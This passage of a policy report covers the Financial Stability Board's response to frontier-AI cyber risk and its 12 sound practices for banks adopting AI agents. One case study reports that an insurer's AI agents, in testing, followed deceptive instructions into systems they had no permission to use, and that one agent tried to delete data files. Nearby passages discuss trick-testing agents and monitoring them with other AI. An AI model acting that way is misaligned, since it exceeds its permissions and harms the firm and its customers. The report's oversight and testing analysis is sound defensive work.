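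The law also does not apply to developers that offer a model only outside the EU, even though someone could use that model to attack a bank in Madrid. Open-weight models with systemic risk must meet the stricter duties too, but a recall order cannot remove copies that people have already downloaded. Neither the Act nor the dated American commitments guarantee defenders a period of early access, which is the control that would help banks most directly.

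### The FSB's work before the letter

Bailey also wrote that the FSB was considering what it could do itself. The FSB first assessed AI's effects on financial stability in 2017 and updated that work in November 2024 with *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. elmerdata describes the 2024 report as the first in a series of four documents over two years, with the August letter as the last.

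The FSB's 2024 report identified several ways AI could make the financial system more fragile. Firms might depend on the same few suppliers, or use similar models and so buy and sell at the same time. Cyberattacks could increase, and firms might rely on models or data that were worse than they realised. The FSB asked authorities to collect better information and check whether their rules were adequate. Its October 2025 report suggested ways to monitor AI adoption and dependence on suppliers.

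AI had a fairly small place in the FSB's plans in November 2025. When its members met in Riyadh that month, they launched new work on stablecoins, non-bank finance and modernising regulation (Financial Stability Board, 2025). They did mention that prices of AI-related securities could fall suddenly.

That changed after Anthropic announced Mythos. The FSB's plenary, its decision-making body, met in London on 1 June, eight weeks after the announcement. Members named frontier models and the war in the Middle East as two new developments that had complicated the risks to finance. According to the FSB, they warned that frontier models "may sharply increase cyber risks" and that rushed patching could add to the problems. Bailey made both points again in August. But the AI project that members discussed in London was a guide to a different subject, how financial firms should adopt AI.

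### Twelve practices for a firm's own AI

The United States, as president of the G20, had requested this guide. The FSB published a draft on 10 June, took comments until 22 July and released the final version on 15 October. Before the draft, the FSB had mostly assessed AI's risks. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* described the draft as the FSB's first move towards operational guidance.

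The Financial Stability Board offers the guide's 12 "sound practices" as a "menu". Large, complex and closely connected firms may need to do more, especially when they use AI in critical work. Small firms can adapt the practices or use only the relevant ones. Firms that follow the practices must still comply with local law.

Practices 1 to 4 concern the whole organisation. Practices 5 to 10 apply to each use of AI, from the first proposal to daily operation, and the last two cover computer security and outside suppliers. The table applies the practices to an invented bank that wants an AI agent to trace late payments and answer customers' questions about them.

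| Practice | What the bank might do |
|---|---|
| 1. Strategic direction and oversight | The board decides whether agents may work with payments at all |
| 2. Governance and accountability | A named executive answers for the agent's mistakes |
| 3. AI risk management | Staff add the agent and its risks to the bank's records |
| 4. Organisational adaptability | Employees learn to supervise agents, and the bank updates its rules as agents change |
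| 5. Risk assessment | The bank estimates the harm a wrong answer could do, before launch and regularly afterwards |
| 6. Technology selection | Engineers check whether a simpler program would do the job |
| 7. Data governance | The bank makes sure the payment records are accurate and secure |
| 8. Explainability and transparency | The agent lists the records behind each answer, or an employee checks the answer |
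| 9. Performance management | Testers run the agent on old cases, then keep measuring its errors |
| 10. Human oversight | An employee approves any refund |
| 11. Cyber and ICT security | Testers try to trick the agent into entering other systems |
| 12. Third-party risk management | Staff can answer customers by hand if the model's supplier fails |

The FSB illustrates some of the practices with case studies. In one, a large life insurer found during testing that its AI agents could follow deceptive instructions to enter systems they had no permission to use. One agent tried to delete data files, according to DIGIT's *12 Steps to Safer AI Adoption in Financial Services* (2026).

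Human oversight is likely to become harder as agents work for longer. The Asian Banker reported that JPMorgan planned to deploy agents in 2026 that could run by themselves for hours. Derek Waldron, the bank's chief analytics officer, thought longer-running agents were not yet ready for companies because of security concerns. A person can approve a single action, such as a refund, but cannot check every step an agent takes overnight. Banks can use another AI system to monitor the agent, but if both run on the same model, they may miss the same mistakes.

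According to the law firm Orrick (2026), the FSB acknowledged that it had not designed the draft's practices to address risks from frontier models, though it thought some of them would help firms respond. The draft's introduction has only a footnote on models that can find flaws and write working attacks, the danger that Bailey later stressed.

Practices 11 and 12 are the most useful against outside attackers. The draft recommends including AI-related attacks in security exercises, sharing threat information, using AI for defence where appropriate and planning for a supplier's failure. A bank that does all this is better prepared whichever model its attackers use. The other ten help much less because they govern the bank's own AI.

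### What respondents wanted and what changed

The Financial Stability Board published responses to the draft from more than 120 organisations and individuals, including JPMorgan Chase, UBS, Visa, Binance, insurers' associations and many small software companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not among them, which is notable because the consultation was about how banks should buy and use AI. They may have responded privately or left it to trade associations.

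The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA), a trade body for large banks, agreed with most of the draft's account of AI's benefits and risks. GFMA (2026) welcomed the recognition that a firm also takes a risk by not adopting AI, but did not want authorities to turn the guide's practices and case studies into prescriptive requirements for all firms.

That concern is reasonable. Skadden's *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) expected the practices to influence supervisors, as Linklaters had, and advised firms to compare their own arrangements with the practices. A strict reading of them could be expensive for a small bank that uses AI only to summarise documents.

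Michelle Bowman, the US Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, chairs the FSB committee behind the practices and seems to share some of the industry's view. She argued in July that regulators should treat low-risk uses of AI more lightly (Campbell, 2026, *Bowman*).

Finance Watch and Better Markets, which campaign for stricter financial regulation, also sent comments, so GFMA does not speak for everyone who replied. Bailey's August warning was about attackers and has little to do with the dispute over how strictly supervisors should apply the practices.

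The FSB kept all 12 practices in the final version and left them voluntary. DIGIT reported that the FSB added material on AI agents, documentation, transparency and outside suppliers. Those additions mainly concern the systems a firm uses itself. Neither DIGIT nor the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞, which also described the final version, mentions a change to the June statement about frontier models. The FSB may have reworded that statement, but the guide's purpose is still to help firms adopt AI responsibly.

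### From the October letter to the plan for 2027

Bailey wrote to the G20's ministers and governors again on 12 October, before their meeting in Bangkok. He listed AI among the risks to the financial system, along with volatile government bonds and private credit. The FSB said the "safe adoption of AI across the financial system" would remain important in 2027 (announcement printed in Basar, 2026, *FSB Chair Sets Out Work on AI & Stablecoins*).

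The announcement does not repeat August's request about how developers release models. It returns to banks' adoption of models, over which FSB members have some power. The letter also introduced reports on modernising regulation, funding for failing banks, and how the FSB's own process helps or hinders members in carrying out agreed policies. The accompanying note was about stablecoins.

The plenary met again in Basel on 16 and 17 November and discussed frontier models as well as the debts of AI companies. 日本時事新聞 reported that members had concluded that the arrival of advanced models had increased the risks to the financial system. This was more definite than their statement in June that the models "may" sharply increase cyber risks. According to a note to the announcement, some jurisdictions use other names for AI, including "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term.

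Members also discussed possible further work on operational resilience, on AI and fraud, and on whether to update the FSB's earlier publications to keep up with AI. The work on operational resilience could address much of the August letter, because it could cover rebuilding systems after an attack and coping when a shared supplier fails. The FSB already has relevant material, including a 2020 toolkit for responding to cyber incidents and a 2025 common format for reporting them to authorities. Adapting these to an attack on several banks at once would fit the FSB's mandate much better than writing rules for AI developers.

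Members considered publishing for comment a set of indicators to measure the risks from investors who use borrowed money in government bond markets. The indicators would help supervisors spot risks like the basis trade, but would not cover the leveraged share funds that Bailey had named in August.

The meeting also received an interim report from a review of how the FSB prepares for crises, led by Andrea Enria, a former head of banking supervision at the ECB. Members agreed that they should tie future preparations more closely to the weaknesses they identify. If they do, they could plan for a cyberattack during a market fall. National tests have mostly treated the two as separate events.

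Eleven weeks after the August letter, the FSB was still discussing what to do about frontier AI, but it had moved AI up its agenda. Its priorities for 2027 are AI, global stablecoins, non-bank finance and cross-border payments, and it will publish the full plan early that year.

Britain takes over the G20 presidency in 2027. Bailey, who runs the Bank of England, will then be advising a group chaired by his own country's government, which may make it easier to put frontier AI on the ministers' agenda. The British government can also draw on AISI, which has tested these models more thoroughly than any financial supervisor. But most of the companies that would have to accept controls on release will still be in the United States and China.
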